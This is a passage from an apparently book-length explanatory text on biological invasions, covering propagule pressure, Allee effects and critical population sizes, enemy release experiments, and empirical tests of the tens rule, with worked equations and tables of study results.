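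## The case that the number released decides

The tens rule counts species, so one escaped parrot counts the same as a planned release of 1,445 weevils. Many ecologists think the number of individuals released is the most important fact about an introduction, and the rule leaves it out. Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn proposed in *The role of propagule pressure in explaining species invasion* (2005) that propagule pressure is a key to why some introduced populations establish and others fail. Simberloff points out in *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions* (2009) that most researchers had looked for the answer in the traits of species, even as evidence for propagule pressure grew.

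Some ecologists call propagule pressure a null model for invasions, meaning an explanation to rule out before trying others. If one kind of finch establishes and another dies out, a researcher should check whether people released 200 of the first and six of the second before crediting the first one's success to its diet or lack of parasites.

Ecologists call the number of individuals in one release the propagule size and the number of releases the propagule number. A hundred starlings released as one flock may fare very differently from a hundred released in ten groups of ten. In *The more you introduce the more you get*, Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn complain that researchers have given "propagule pressure" at least three meanings, so it helps to check what a study counted.

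### What a large release guards against

A larger group is less likely to die out through a run of early deaths, which is how most lines that start from a single founder end. It is also more likely to survive a bad season. If a frost kills 90% of the animals, a group of 100 has about ten left, but a group of ten has about one. Williams, Brockerhoff and colleagues explain in *Probing the role of propagule pressure, stochasticity, and Allee effects on invasion* (2021) that bad weather affects large and small populations alike, but it can leave a small one with so few members that ordinary accidents kill the rest.

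Inbreeding is another danger, because the descendants of a few founders have to mate with relatives, which exposes harmful mutations that usually stay hidden. The 1,445 weevils were the founders in a biological control programme against yellow starthistle, a weed of the western United States. According to *Climate‐Associated Genetic Variation in Native and Introduced Populations of Eustenopus villosus*, the size of that release may explain why the weevils there kept their genetic diversity.

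A small group can avoid much of this damage if it multiplies quickly. In the early 1950s, about ten common wall lizards from northern Italy founded a population in Cincinnati that has since grown large and spread through the city. In *Surviving the Squeeze*, Bode, Mason and colleagues (2026) sequenced the genomes of lizards from both places and found signs of inbreeding in the Cincinnati lizards, but little loss of genetic diversity and only a small increase in harmful mutations. The population probably grew so fast that it spent few generations at a dangerously small size. Like the bee that spread across North America from one mated female, the lizards show that a population can spread without a large release.

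### The Allee effect and the critical population size

Small populations can grow slowly for reasons other than luck and inbreeding. Animals that are few and scattered may not find mates. Species that hunt or defend themselves in groups are worse at it when the group is small, and predators that eat a fixed number of prey take a larger share of a small population. Ecologists call this the Allee effect, after the American zoologist Warder Allee.

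*Pushed beyond the brink* distinguishes weak Allee effects from strong ones. With a weak Allee effect, a very small population grows more slowly than a somewhat larger one, but its members still replace themselves on average. With a strong Allee effect, a population below a critical size tends to shrink, even in a place that would suit a larger one. Unpredictable conditions can turn a weak Allee effect into a strong one.

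The difference shows on a graph of growth per individual against population size. Without an Allee effect, the curve starts at its highest point and falls as food and space run short, reaching zero at the size where the population levels off. With a weak Allee effect, the curve starts lower but still above zero, rises to a peak and then falls. With a strong one, it starts below zero, crosses zero at the critical population size, peaks, and crosses zero again on the way down. *How Hives Collapse* finds this kind of curve in a model of honey bees, where a hive with too few bees loses them faster than it can raise new ones.

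A simple equation produces a critical size. The version below comes from *Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia*, a study of common ragweed, with its term for extra deaths left out:

Nₜ₊₁ = λNₜ × Nₜ/(Nₜ + θ)

Nₜ is the population in one generation and Nₜ₊₁ the population in the next. Each individual that reproduces leaves λ offspring, and the share that reproduces is Nₜ/(Nₜ + θ). The parameter θ sets the strength of the Allee effect and equals the population size at which half the individuals reproduce. The population stays the same size when λNₜ/(Nₜ + θ) = 1, which gives a critical size of θ/(λ − 1).

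If λ is 2 and θ is 30, the critical size is 30, because 15 members of a population that size reproduce and leave 30 offspring. A population of 100 grows to about 154 in the next generation, while a population of 10 shrinks to 5 and then to about 1. The equation has no upper limit on growth, so it describes only the early stages.

Anything that kills members before they breed raises the critical size. If a fraction P dies in each generation, the critical size becomes θ/[(1 − P)((1 − P)λ − 1)]. In the example, killing a quarter of the population in every generation raises the critical size from 30 to 80. If half are killed, no release is large enough, because the population would only replace itself even if every survivor reproduced.

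### One release of 100 or ten releases of 10

Suppose someone has 100 animals to release and the critical size is 30. If they release all 100 at one site, the population starts well above the critical size and grows. If they instead release ten at each of ten distant sites, every population starts below the critical size, shrinks and dies out.

Ten small releases at the same site can succeed if they follow one another quickly. In the equation, one release per generation raises the population from 10 to 15, 20, 26 and then 34, passing the critical size at the fifth release. With one release every second generation, the population never exceeds 14. According to *Sources of Variation Influencing the Probability of Invasion and Establishment*, a US National Academies chapter on the animals that ships discharge with ballast water, small discharges close together can act like one large one, and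 a single large discharge may start an invasion where steady small ones do not.

Ten releases of ten animals do better than one release of 100 if there is no critical size and local disasters are common. Suppose each site has a 60% chance of a flood or fire that kills every animal soon after the release. A single release of 100 then fails at least 60% of the time. With the birth and death rates used earlier (1.1 and 1.0), ten founders at a site that escapes disaster have a 61% chance of starting a lasting population, so each small release succeeds about 25% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 94%. If the 60% risk is instead of a drought that kills the animals at all ten sites, that chance falls to about 40%.

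Experiments with a fixed number of animals have had mixed results. In *Parsing propagule pressure* (2018), Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues put red flour beetles into 842 boxes of corn flour, a poor food for them. Every box received 20 beetles, either all at once or in two, four or five equal groups, one per generation. After seven generations, about 98% of the boxes with five releases still had beetles, compared with about 80% of those with one or two. Later arrivals often restarted a population that had died out, which happened at least once in 104 of the 602 boxes with repeated releases.

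However, this comparison favors the small releases. By the time of the count, the boxes with one release had gone seven generations without new beetles, while those with five had gone only three. When Koontz and colleagues compared boxes three generations after their last release, the difference between one release and five was no longer statistically significant.

Sinclair and Arnott, in *Strength in size not numbers*, got the opposite result with *Hemimysis anomala*, a small shrimp-like animal that has invaded North American waters. They stocked 108 outdoor tanks with different numbers of animals, in one, two or four weekly additions. Single large additions produced bigger populations that were more likely to survive.

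Mating may explain the difference. The female flour beetles had probably mated before they arrived, so even four beetles could include several females ready to lay eggs. Sinclair and Arnott used males, and females that were not carrying young, so their animals had to find mates in a 200-litre tank. Computer simulations by Drolet and Locke, described by Koontz and colleagues, fit this explanation, because several small releases did better without an Allee effect and a few large ones did better with it. But in simulations of bird introductions, a single large release did best in every case, even when conditions varied greatly. People who release insects to control pests have settled on a rule of thumb that allows for both possibilities. According to *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests*, either a few large releases or many small ones consistently do best in models.

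### Fifty-six studies of release size and success

*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) was the first quantitative review of whether larger releases establish more often. It covers 56 studies, selected from about 3,000 papers, that tested the question statistically. These studies contained 96 separate results, of which 61 were on vertebrates, 25 on invertebrates and 10 on plants.

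The average effect was 0.47 on a transformed correlation scale, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.59. That corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Individual results varied a great deal. The effect was weaker in plants, perhaps because many can reproduce without a partner. The effect was about as strong in experiments as in historical records. Cassey and colleagues found no sign that researchers had left negative results unpublished.

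In the eleven studies that were experiments with usable raw data, each tenfold increase in the number released multiplied the odds of establishment by 11.1, with an interval of 7.0 to 18.5. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a release with a 20% chance of establishing has odds of 0.25. Multiplying that by 11.1 gives odds of about 2.8, or a 74% chance.

The number released mattered most between 10 and 100 individuals. Groups near the bottom of this range usually failed and groups near the top usually succeeded, although some groups of fewer than ten had a better than 80% chance of success. Cassey and colleagues conclude that authorities should aim to cut releases to single figures or to zero. However, the experiments counted a population as a success if it was still alive after a set period longer than one generation, so some might have died out later.

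### Releases of known size in the field

Williams and colleagues tested release size and the Allee effect with a leaf-eating beetle, *Neolema ogloblini*, which New Zealand imported from Brazil to control a weed. They placed about a square metre of potted food plants at each of 30 sites, at least 500 metres apart. They released 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 unmated adult beetles at each site, using five sites for each release size. The beetles had one summer to breed, and the researchers estimated the number of new adults by counting the foamy white cases in which the young turn into adults.

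Larger releases were more likely to establish. Growth per beetle first rose with the number released and then fell, as expected if small groups have trouble finding mates and large ones run short of food. Williams and colleagues interpret this as support for an Allee effect, but they could not fully separate that effect from the effect of chance deaths, which also harm the smallest groups most. A single summer is also too short to show that a population can sustain itself.

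Memmott, Craze and colleagues followed their releases for much longer. These were the 55 psyllid releases described earlier, made along a 135-kilometre line in New Zealand. The number released affected survival only in the first year, when most colonies shrank. Colonies that survived that year had a 96% chance of surviving afterwards, unless something destroyed the site, and they then grew exponentially. A large release therefore helps mainly by getting a population through its first year.

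The psyllids showed no sign of an Allee effect. *Translating macroecological models to predict microbial establishment probability in an agricultural inoculant* gives the probability that N founders succeed as 1 − q^(N^c), where q is the chance that a single founder fails. When c is 1, the founders have equal and independent chances, and a c above 1 means that small groups do worse than this, as they would with an Allee effect. The psyllid results fit a c of about 0.5, in line with the falling chance per insect in the earlier table. Differences between sites might hide a mild Allee effect, but some releases of just two psyllids succeeded, so there can't have been a high critical size at every site.

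The critical population size can also vary within a species. In *The role of propagule pressure in experimental bark beetle invasions*, Chase, Kelly and colleagues (2023) released two species of bark beetle near cut logs, one in New Zealand and the other in North America. Larger releases were more successful for both species. They detected an Allee effect only in *Hylurgus ligniperda*, and its critical size was smaller when they released the beetles one metre from the logs instead of ten. Beetles that fly farther are more likely to get lost, so a larger group is needed for enough of them to meet at the same log.

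### Objections from the bird records

Much of the early evidence came from New Zealand, where settlers formed acclimatisation societies to import animals and kept records of what they released. *Spatial Dynamics of Invasion* cites an analysis of 496 introductions of 79 bird species there, in which repeated introduction was the strongest predictor of establishment. Critics suspected that ecologists kept finding the same pattern because they were repeatedly analysing the same birds.

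Cassey and colleagues tested this by grouping studies that shared data. The average effect in the New Zealand bird studies was 0.74, but its interval of 0.48 to 0.99 overlapped the interval for the overall average. The effect may be somewhat stronger in New Zealand, but the pattern does not depend on those studies.

A harder objection to answer is that people may have released more of a species because it was already doing well. Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, point out that managers often added game birds to established populations to give hunters more to shoot. One database lists a total of 4,114,235 common pheasants for a single introduction. That total probably reflects the demand for shooting more than the number of birds needed to establish a population. The bias can also run the other way if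 people stop releasing a species once it has established and keep releasing one that fails.

Moulton and Cropper examined 832 bird introductions from that database. They found no significant difference in success between totals of 2 to 10 birds released and totals of 11 to 100, the range where numbers should matter most if Cassey and colleagues are right. But their figures do show success rising at larger totals.

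| Total number of birds released | Introductions | Share that established |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 227 | 28% |
| 11 to 100 | 308 | 34% |
| 101 to about 500 | 174 | 51% |
| More than about 500 | 123 | 44% |

Moulton and Cropper also found a significant positive trend when they analysed the introductions individually, but they give it little weight because the totals combine releases from different years and places. A total of 200 birds might have been released as one flock or in 20 groups of ten. Such records can't show how many birds it takes to found a population, and the increase above 100 could come partly from people adding birds to populations that had already established.

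Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the number to release before anyone knows the outcome, so the success of the psyllids and leaf beetles could not have led to larger releases. The experiments are therefore the best evidence that releasing more individuals causes more populations to establish, even though they cover far fewer species than the historical records.

### When the species or the place matters more

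Cassey and colleagues found that the number released had a noticeably weaker effect in analyses that included other variables, such as the traits of the species. One possible reason is that larger releases tend to coincide with other causes of success. If people tend to release more of the species that breed quickly, for example, fast breeding will make large releases look more effective than they are. The drop could also be partly a statistical side effect, because when variables are correlated, an analysis can divide the same effect between them.

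Experiments can't settle how much the number released matters compared with other causes, because most of them use one species in places that suit it. Historical records cover a much wider range of species and places, and in them the place can matter more than the number released. Moulton and Cropper cite a worldwide analysis of bird introductions by Redding and colleagues, who found that conditions at the location were the main influence and the number released an important secondary one. In Minnesota, 85,000 chukars, a kind of partridge, were released but did not establish a lasting population. Of 17 game bird species released in the mainland United States, 13 always failed there, but ten of those 13 succeeded elsewhere.

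The number released matters a lot for reptiles, but not where the climate is unsuitable. *Herping the African Continent*, a 2026 review, suggests that low numbers may be the main reason most escaped pet reptiles and amphibians in Africa never established populations. Up to 2011, only one introduced reptile had established in South Africa, the Brahminy blind snake, whose females reproduce without males. But the review also notes that southern Africa's climate does not suit the green iguana, so releasing more iguanas there would not help them establish.

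Where conditions are poor but survivable, large numbers can partly make up for them. *Synergistic Effects of Microenvironmental Heterogeneity and Propagule Pressure Drive the Adaptive Expansion*, a 2025 field test of an invasive wetland plant in a dry region, found that the amount of seed was the strongest predictor of establishment. Heavy sowing helped most on the middle and upper parts of slopes, where water was scarce. Sowing more seeds probably raised the chance that some landed in a damp spot.

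The number needed therefore depends on the place. *Translocation effects on regional and local population viability and connectivity* (2026) used a model to estimate how many lynx would have to be released in the eastern Alps to keep the risk of extinction below 5%. The two largest patches of habitat needed 50 and 44 animals. In a third patch, releasing 38 left a 32% risk, and in all the remaining patches the risk stayed above 50%.

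If numbers matter, reducing arrivals should prevent invasions, but a modest reduction may achieve little. Brockerhoff, Kimberley and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting how altering propagule pressure changes establishment*, compared 13,828 border interceptions of 444 beetle species with the species that had established in the United States and New Zealand. They found that establishment does not rise in proportion to arrivals, so treatments such as heating or fumigating wood must be highly effective to reduce invasions substantially. Suppose each arriving beetle has an independent 5% chance of starting a lasting population. With 100 arrivals, establishment is 99% likely. Stopping half the beetles lowers that only to 92%, stopping 90% lowers it to 40%, and stopping 99% lowers it to 5%. With a strong Allee effect, a smaller reduction might be enough if it keeps every arriving group below the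 critical size.

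## Whether losing enemies makes a population grow

Most ecologists agree that introduced species usually leave enemies behind, but they disagree about whether this makes a population grow. Enemy loss means that fewer kinds of enemy attack a population, or attack it less often, than before the move. It is called enemy release if it also raises survival, reproduction or population growth, which can happen only if those enemies held the species back at home.

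The benefit of losing enemies depends on what share of deaths they caused. In the earlier example, leaving behind enemies that caused half of all deaths raised a single founder's chance of starting a lasting line from 9.1% to 55%. If the enemies caused only 2% of deaths, the chance rises to 10.9%. Adding a second founder would help more than losing those enemies, since two founders have a 17% chance even with all their enemies present.

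A species can also lose enemies and become more common mainly for another reason. The oak gall wasp *Neuroterus saltatorius* is more abundant in its introduced range, and parasitoids (insects whose young eat their host alive) attack it less often there. Both differences are consistent with enemy release, but when researchers reduced parasitoid attack in both ranges, more of the protected wasps still died in the native range. This difference in deaths from other causes contributed more to the wasp's survival in its introduced range than the drop in attacks did. The oaks there may suit it better.

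### How strongly enemies limit species at home

Ecologists have often kept enemies away from native species in the wild to see how much more common they become. Across 615 comparisons from 170 such studies, removing enemies raised abundance or total weight by an average of 0.73 standard deviations (95% interval 0.65 to 0.83). An effect of 0.5 is commonly considered moderate and 0.8 large. The average effect varies by type of species and habitat.

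| Protected species | On land | In the sea | In fresh water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and algae | 0.38 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| Invertebrates | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Vertebrates | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.31 (few results) |

Land plants gained least, yet most experiments on enemy release use them. Those experiments may understate what a seaweed or a marine snail could gain. However, many enemies of water plants are generalists, and a water plant may meet similar ones wherever it is introduced. Land plants more often have specialist insects that they can leave behind completely.

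Removing enemies sometimes made a species less common, because the enemies had been eating its stronger competitors. For other species, removing enemies made little difference. Common ragweed left many of its enemies behind when it reached Europe from North America. But when researchers kept enemies off ragweed in its native range, this affected the plants much less than soil disturbance or the density of surrounding ragweed did. Losing those enemies probably played a small part in the European invasion.

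In *A mechanistic framework of enemy release*, Brian and Catford describe the benefit of release as the product of three factors: the harm enemies do, the diversity of enemies and the host's adaptation to them. The benefit is therefore small if any one of these is close to zero.

### Fewer attacks, but no clear gain in fitness

The evidence for enemy release is weaker when researchers measure effects on the host than when they count its enemies. The preprint *How strong is enemy release?* (Zeng, Schembri and colleagues, 2023) compiled 691 measurements from plants, animals and algae around the world. In 311 comparisons between a species' native and introduced ranges, the species faced on average 30% as much enemy pressure in the introduced range. In the other 380, introduced species faced 57% as much pressure as related native species.

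Although enemy pressure was lower on average for introduced populations, it was higher in 36% of the comparisons. The reduction was consistently large when researchers counted kinds of enemy and smaller when they measured damage. When they measured fitness, meaning how well the host survives and reproduces, they found no significant difference.

Losing enemies may still raise fitness modestly, but such a gain is hard to detect because weather, soil and competitors also affect fitness. If enemy loss were the main reason introduced species flourish, though, a collection of this size should show a clear gain.

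The reduction was greater in molluscs and fish than in insects and algae. It is harder to predict which plants will benefit. *In poor taste* (Xirocostas, Slavich and colleagues, 2025) found that the traits that make leaves good to eat did not correlate with how far plants had escaped their above-ground enemies.

In an earlier review, Jonathan Jeschke and Tina Heger counted how many tests supported the hypothesis instead of averaging their measurements. They collected 248 tests from 163 articles. The hypothesis was supported by 105 tests, 101 cast doubt on it, and 42 gave inconsistent results, for example because it held in two regions and failed in two others. Ryo, Jeschke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning with the hierarchy‐of‐hypotheses (HoH) approach discovers novel pattern*, then used an algorithm to find which differences between the tests best predicted their results. The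 algorithm splits the tests into two groups whose results differ as much as possible, and keeps splitting each group until no further split is statistically significant.

The results depended heavily on the type of comparison. Tests that compared a species in its native and introduced ranges tended to support the hypothesis. Tests that compared introduced species with natives, invasive introduced species with non-invasive ones, or introduced plants and animals with and without enemies more often counted against it. Observational studies also supported it more often than experiments did. The counts give a careful experiment and a rough survey the same weight, so the near tie between 105 and 101 doesn't mean that the hypothesis is right half the time.

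Colautti and colleagues found a similar split in 25 older studies. Ten of the twelve that compared native and introduced ranges supported the hypothesis. Of the thirteen that compared introduced and native species in the same place, only four supported it, and another four found the opposite.

Their explanation is that introduced species all tend to lose enemies in the move, even those that never become common. Comparing a species' native and introduced ranges will therefore usually show a loss, but that loss can't explain why one species spread across a continent and another stayed in a few gardens. Tests that compared invasive and non-invasive introduced species address this difference directly, and most did not support enemy release.

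Researchers who compare ranges can also attribute a difference to enemies when it has another cause. The earlier tests showed that black cherry seedlings die less often from soil disease in Europe than in America. But Colautti and colleagues point out that the seedlings also grew more than twice as well in European soil, even after researchers had sterilised the soil from both places. Something other than living enemies, probably the soil's chemistry or structure, caused the extra growth.

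### What newcomers meet instead

An introduced species leaves one set of enemies and competitors behind and meets another. Competition seems to be the strongest source of this biotic resistance to alien plants, followed by above-ground enemies, according to a 2026 meta-analysis by Sheppard and colleagues. A plant that has escaped the insects that eat it still has to compete for light, water and root space with the plants already there.

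Local enemies may be bad at attacking a newcomer. The rose-ringed parakeet nests in tree holes, and in part of its introduced range the local predators are too large to reach its eggs. But a newcomer may also be bad at defending itself against enemies it has never met. Colautti and colleagues add that a few founders carry only some of their species' genetic defences, which could make their descendants more vulnerable to disease. They cite a study in which introduced marine animals had fewer kinds of parasite than native populations but more than twice the average rate of infection. By contrast, the 26 animal species described earlier had lower rates of infection in their introduced range, so the number of enemy species is an unreliable guide to how many individuals become infected.

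Some introduced plants succeed even though local enemies attack them heavily. *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities* describes an experiment with 39 plant species and 20 species of plant-eating invertebrate in 160 small artificial communities. The introduced plants supported more kinds of herbivore than the native plants did, and herbivores ate a larger share of their growth. The introduced plants still made up most of the plant material. Enemy release can't explain this, but their fast growth probably does.

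Biologists imported two species of gall fly, enemies of spotted knapweed, to North America to control the weed, but the flies may have ended up helping it. Deer mice began eating the fly larvae, which at times made up as much as 86% of their diet. That left too few flies to control the weed, and the mice spread its seeds as they fed.

Introduced plants also lose species that help them, such as pollinators. UNSW Sydney's *Missing home*, a news release about a study led by Angela Moles, reports that in their native range, plants had nearly twice as many helpful partner species as in the places they had invaded, and interacted with them 2.3 times as often. A plant that loses both its leaf beetles and its best pollinators may gain nothing overall.

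### Whether the relief lasts

Enemy release may be temporary if local enemies gradually learn or evolve to attack a newcomer. The best evidence is the earlier finding that European plants with a longer history in North America have more diseases. *When the novelty wears off* (2025) also reports that invasive plants often accumulate generalist enemies, and attributes this to traits associated with fast growth and rapid reproduction. The traits that help a plant spread may therefore also make it more attractive to enemies. By contrast, Xirocostas and colleagues found no link between time since arrival and escape from leaf damage in Australia.

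Old enemies can also arrive later, even after 150 years. Houndstongue, a European weed, reached North America in the mid-nineteenth century and spread widely. Duncan and Williams (2020) report in *Life history variation in an invasive plant is associated with climate* that a specialist herbivore has recently colonised the plant's introduced range.

Some invasions collapse without anyone importing an enemy. Argentine ants spread through parts of New Zealand after their discovery there in 1990. *The widespread collapse of an invasive species* (Cooling and colleagues, 2012) reports that their populations had collapsed at 40% of the sites surveyed. Populations had lasted about 14 years on average, and other ants had since partly or fully recovered. Disease is one possible cause, but the researchers did not establish why the populations collapsed.

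We would expect an invader's population to boom and then collapse if enemies caught up with it, but exhausted food, inbreeding or a change in the weather could produce the same pattern. The ants are therefore weaker evidence about enemies than the prickly pear, which collapsed after people released a moth that they could watch eating it.

### Removing enemies in both ranges

The design used for soapbush, which removes enemies in both the native and introduced ranges, could settle whether losing enemies makes a particular species' population grow, if researchers also measured population growth. If protection from enemies has little effect in either range, the enemies that the species lost were not holding it back. If protection helps equally in both, new enemies in the introduced range are doing as much harm as the old ones did.

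Only a few researchers have removed enemies in both the native and introduced ranges, and most of them measured only one part of the life cycle. Three of these experiments used soapbush, cheatgrass and houndstongue.

| Plant and enemies removed | Effect in native range | Effect in introduced range |
|---|---|---|
| Soapbush: fungi and insects | Survival 41% higher in shaded forest | No effect on survival |
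| Cheatgrass: seed-eating rodents | 25.6 seedlings per cage instead of 10.4 | 11.2 seedlings per cage instead of 11.0 |
| Houndstongue: insects | 35% more seeds | No significant effect on seeds |

All three plants benefited from protection against enemies in their home range but not in the new range, as the hypothesis predicts. The soapbush experiment also shows that enemies can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Fungicide alone raised survival by 19% and insecticide alone by 12%, but the two together raised it by 41%.

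In *Enemy release from the effects of generalist granivores can facilitate Bromus tectorum*, Lucero, Schaffner and colleagues (2019) sowed 100 cheatgrass seeds in each cage at four sites in Iran and five in the Great Basin. Half the cages had a hole that let rodents in. After a year, the open cages had about as many plants in Iran as in the Great Basin. Cheatgrass therefore established no better in America, after escaping the rodents, than it did in Iran with rodents eating its seeds. The escape seems to have made up for American conditions that were otherwise worse for the seedlings.

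Cheatgrass may still have gained an advantage over its neighbours. Lucero and colleagues offered trays of different seeds to rodents in the Great Basin and in western Asia. The Great Basin rodents generally avoided cheatgrass in favour of native grasses, but the rodents in western Asia did not.

A plant can also escape some of its enemies but not others, so testing only one kind can mislead. Lucero, Mahdavi Arab and colleagues (2020), in *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition*, tested tansy, a European plant that has invaded America, and Canada goldenrod, an American plant that has invaded Europe. They planted 90 plots in each of three gardens, in Germany, Hungary and Montana, and sprayed half the plots with insecticide. They also grew both plants in greenhouses, in sterilised and unsterilised soil. Tansy had escaped harm from insects but not from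 soil organisms, though its escape from insects depended on whether goldenrod grew beside it. Goldenrod had escaped harm from soil organisms but not from insects.

These experiments measured seedlings, survival or plant weight. *Testing Hypotheses for Exotic Plant Success* (Williams, Auge and Maron, 2010) went further and estimated population growth for houndstongue, using three populations in Germany and three in Montana. Wider surveys found 10.9 adult plants per square metre in Montana and 2.7 in the native range. One possible explanation for the difference was that a weevil whose larvae bore into the plant's roots in Europe did not live in the United States at the time.

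Half the plants in the experiment received insecticide every three weeks during the growing season. In Germany, 83% of the untreated plants had weevil larvae in their roots, compared with 11% of the treated ones. The treated plants there produced more seed but were no more likely to survive.

The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that houndstongue does better on disturbed ground in Montana. Natural disturbance was about equally common in Montana and Germany, affecting roughly 12% of the ground in each. The researchers cleared small plots, turned over the soil as burrowing animals do, and sowed houndstongue seed. Other plants soon filled the cleared plots in Germany but returned slowly in Montana. In Montana, few houndstongue seedlings survived to age one on undisturbed ground, but many more survived on disturbed ground. Disturbance made little difference to their survival in Germany.

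Williams, Auge and Maron put these results into a model that estimates λ, the factor by which a population multiplies each year. Removing insects in Germany raised λ by an average of 0.054. If the insects came to Montana and cut seed production as much as they did in Germany, λ would fall by only 0.034. Disturbance had a much larger effect in Montana, mainly because more seedlings survived. Escaping the insects therefore explained little of houndstongue's success, even though they clearly harmed it in Germany.

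A small change in λ matters over decades. A population with a λ of 1.10 grows 6.7-fold in 20 years, and lowering λ by 0.034 reduces that to 3.6-fold. The forecast for Montana could also be too low, because it assumes the insects would do the same harm there as in Germany. They might do more if they arrived without their own enemies, as the cactus moth did in Australia. The model is also limited because it rests on three sites in each range. Its estimates for Montana put λ below 1 except under the heaviest disturbance, which would mean a successful invader was shrinking. The model is therefore more useful for comparing causes than for predicting how fast houndstongue will spread.

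The effect of seed loss on population growth also differs between species. Protecting plants from insects raised population growth far more in nodding thistle than in houndstongue. Seed damage matters most where a shortage of seeds limits the population, and houndstongue populations depended more on seedling survival.

All these plants were already successful invaders when researchers chose them, so the experiments can't show whether enemy release helps a new population establish itself. Testing that requires records of introductions that failed. Kishinevsky, Ferrer-Suay and Ives make this point in *Enemy release of introduced parasitoids does not affect their establishment or success* and report that enemy release did not affect whether introduced parasitoids established or succeeded. The result covers only one group of insects, but it is evidence against the idea that populations establish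 because they left their enemies behind.

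## How often introductions succeed, and what follows when attempts are many

Any test of the tens rule needs records of failed introductions, because the rule is about how many species fail. Williamson and Fitter put the success rate at about 10% for each step, give or take a factor of two. Most ecologists who have counted since then found higher rates, and much higher rates for vertebrates.

### Half of the animals that crossed the Atlantic

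*Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) covers all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. People had introduced about 5% of these species to the other continent. About half of the introduced species established populations there, and about half of those spread. Roughly one introduced species in four therefore became invasive, compared with one in a hundred under the tens rule.

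Jeschke and Strayer found that the direction of travel made no clear difference. Their results supported neither the argument of some ecologists that Eurasian animals are exceptionally good invaders, nor that of others that North America is harder to invade because its wildlife is richer and less disturbed.

Jeschke (2008) extended the count to mammals and birds worldwide in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*. Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012) did the same for establishment in amphibians and reptiles in *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders*.

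| Introduced animals | Share that established | Share of established species that became invasive |
|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 10% |
| Fish, mammals and birds, between Europe and North America | about 50% | about 50% |
| Mammals, worldwide | 79% | 63% |
| Birds, worldwide | 50% | 34% |
| Amphibians, worldwide | 56% (206 of 371 records) | not counted |
| Reptiles, worldwide | 47% (560 of 1,201 records) | not counted |

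The table's figures for amphibians and reptiles are recorded successes divided by all recorded introductions. Ferreira and colleagues report higher averages, 67% and 62%. An average across species or places can exceed the overall share because it gives a species with two records the same weight as one with fifty. Success rates were lower in Europe and North America, where the records are presumably better, but still above 10%.

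Jeschke and colleagues collected 74 published tests of the rule, 50 of them about the step from introduction to establishment. They counted a test as support if the success rate was between 5 and 20%, as evidence against the rule if it was above 25%, and as undecided otherwise. Even with this wide range, only 28% of the tests supported the rule. Support was stronger for plants and invertebrates than for vertebrates, but no more than half of the tests supported the rule in any group. According to *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi*, Jeschke and Pyšek have since proposed a 25% rule for plants and invertebrates.

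### The same plants, different rates

Pfadenhauer and Bradley tested the last step, from established to invasive, using a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plant species. They called a plant invasive if it had negative impacts. They found that, on average, 17% of the established plants in a country were invasive, and 25% of those on a continent. *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from their research centre, NE CASC, suggests a "twenties rule" instead.

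The rate ranged from 7.2% in some mainland areas to about a third on tropical islands. It averaged 11.1% in the north-eastern United States and the neighbouring Canadian provinces, so the tens rule still works there. NE CASC advises land managers to keep assuming about 10% in areas with low rates, and to assume 20% or more on islands or in the tropics.

The share of introduced species that do harm can be higher for a continent than for any country in it. Suppose the same 20 introduced plants grow in all four countries of a continent, and a different two do harm in each country. The rate in every country is 10%. The rate for the continent is 40%, because a plant counts as harmful there if it does harm in any one country, and eight of the 20 do.

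The definition of "invasive" matters just as much. Jeschke and Strayer counted species that spread, whereas Pfadenhauer and Bradley counted those that did harm, which explains part of the gap between their results. In Australia, about 2,200 introduced plants had established, according to Smith's *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment* (1999). Half of them were on some kind of weed list, but the authorities had declared only about 220 noxious. The success rate for the last step of the tens rule is therefore 50% if "invasive" means listed as a weed, or 10% if it means declared noxious. Experts also disagree about individual species. Of 134 plants that the published lists did not class as weeds, a panel of weed managers thought half were weeds.

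### Failures that nobody recorded

Williamson and two colleagues defended the rule in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*. They compared records of introduced birds with those in an earlier study. Besides the missing failures already mentioned, they found that people report invasive species more often than non-invasive ones, which inflates the rate for the last step.

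For the 10% figure to be right, a very large number of failures must have gone unrecorded. If only one amphibian introduction in ten succeeds, the 206 recorded successes imply about 1,854 failures, but the records contain 165. People would have missed ten failures for every one they recorded. That is believable for frogs that arrive by accident in a crate of plants and die unnoticed, but less believable for mammals and birds that people released on purpose, often at some expense. Biological control releases, which are better recorded, also established far more than 10% of the time, though experts had chosen those species. The true rate for vertebrates is probably lower than the published one, but there is no good estimate of how much lower.

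Unrecorded failures matter less for the last step, because the share of established species that become harmful is calculated without the species that died out. The records could still leave out established plants that nobody has noticed because they do no harm. Pfadenhauer and Bradley reduced this problem by taking their range of 7.2 to 33.8% only from places with at least 2,000 recorded non-native species.

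Most established plants do no recorded harm in most places, and that part of the tens rule still holds. Ten per cent is a fair estimate for the last step, from established to harmful, in Britain or New England, but it is too low for most of the world's plants. For vertebrates it is probably too low at both steps, and if the published figures are roughly right, an escaped mammal is more likely to establish than to die out.

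### A hundred attempts at one per cent

Even where the success rate really is low, a country can expect invasions if enough species arrive. The earlier formula for founders also applies to whole introductions. If each introduction has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of attempts | Each has a 0.1% chance | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 10% chance |
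|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

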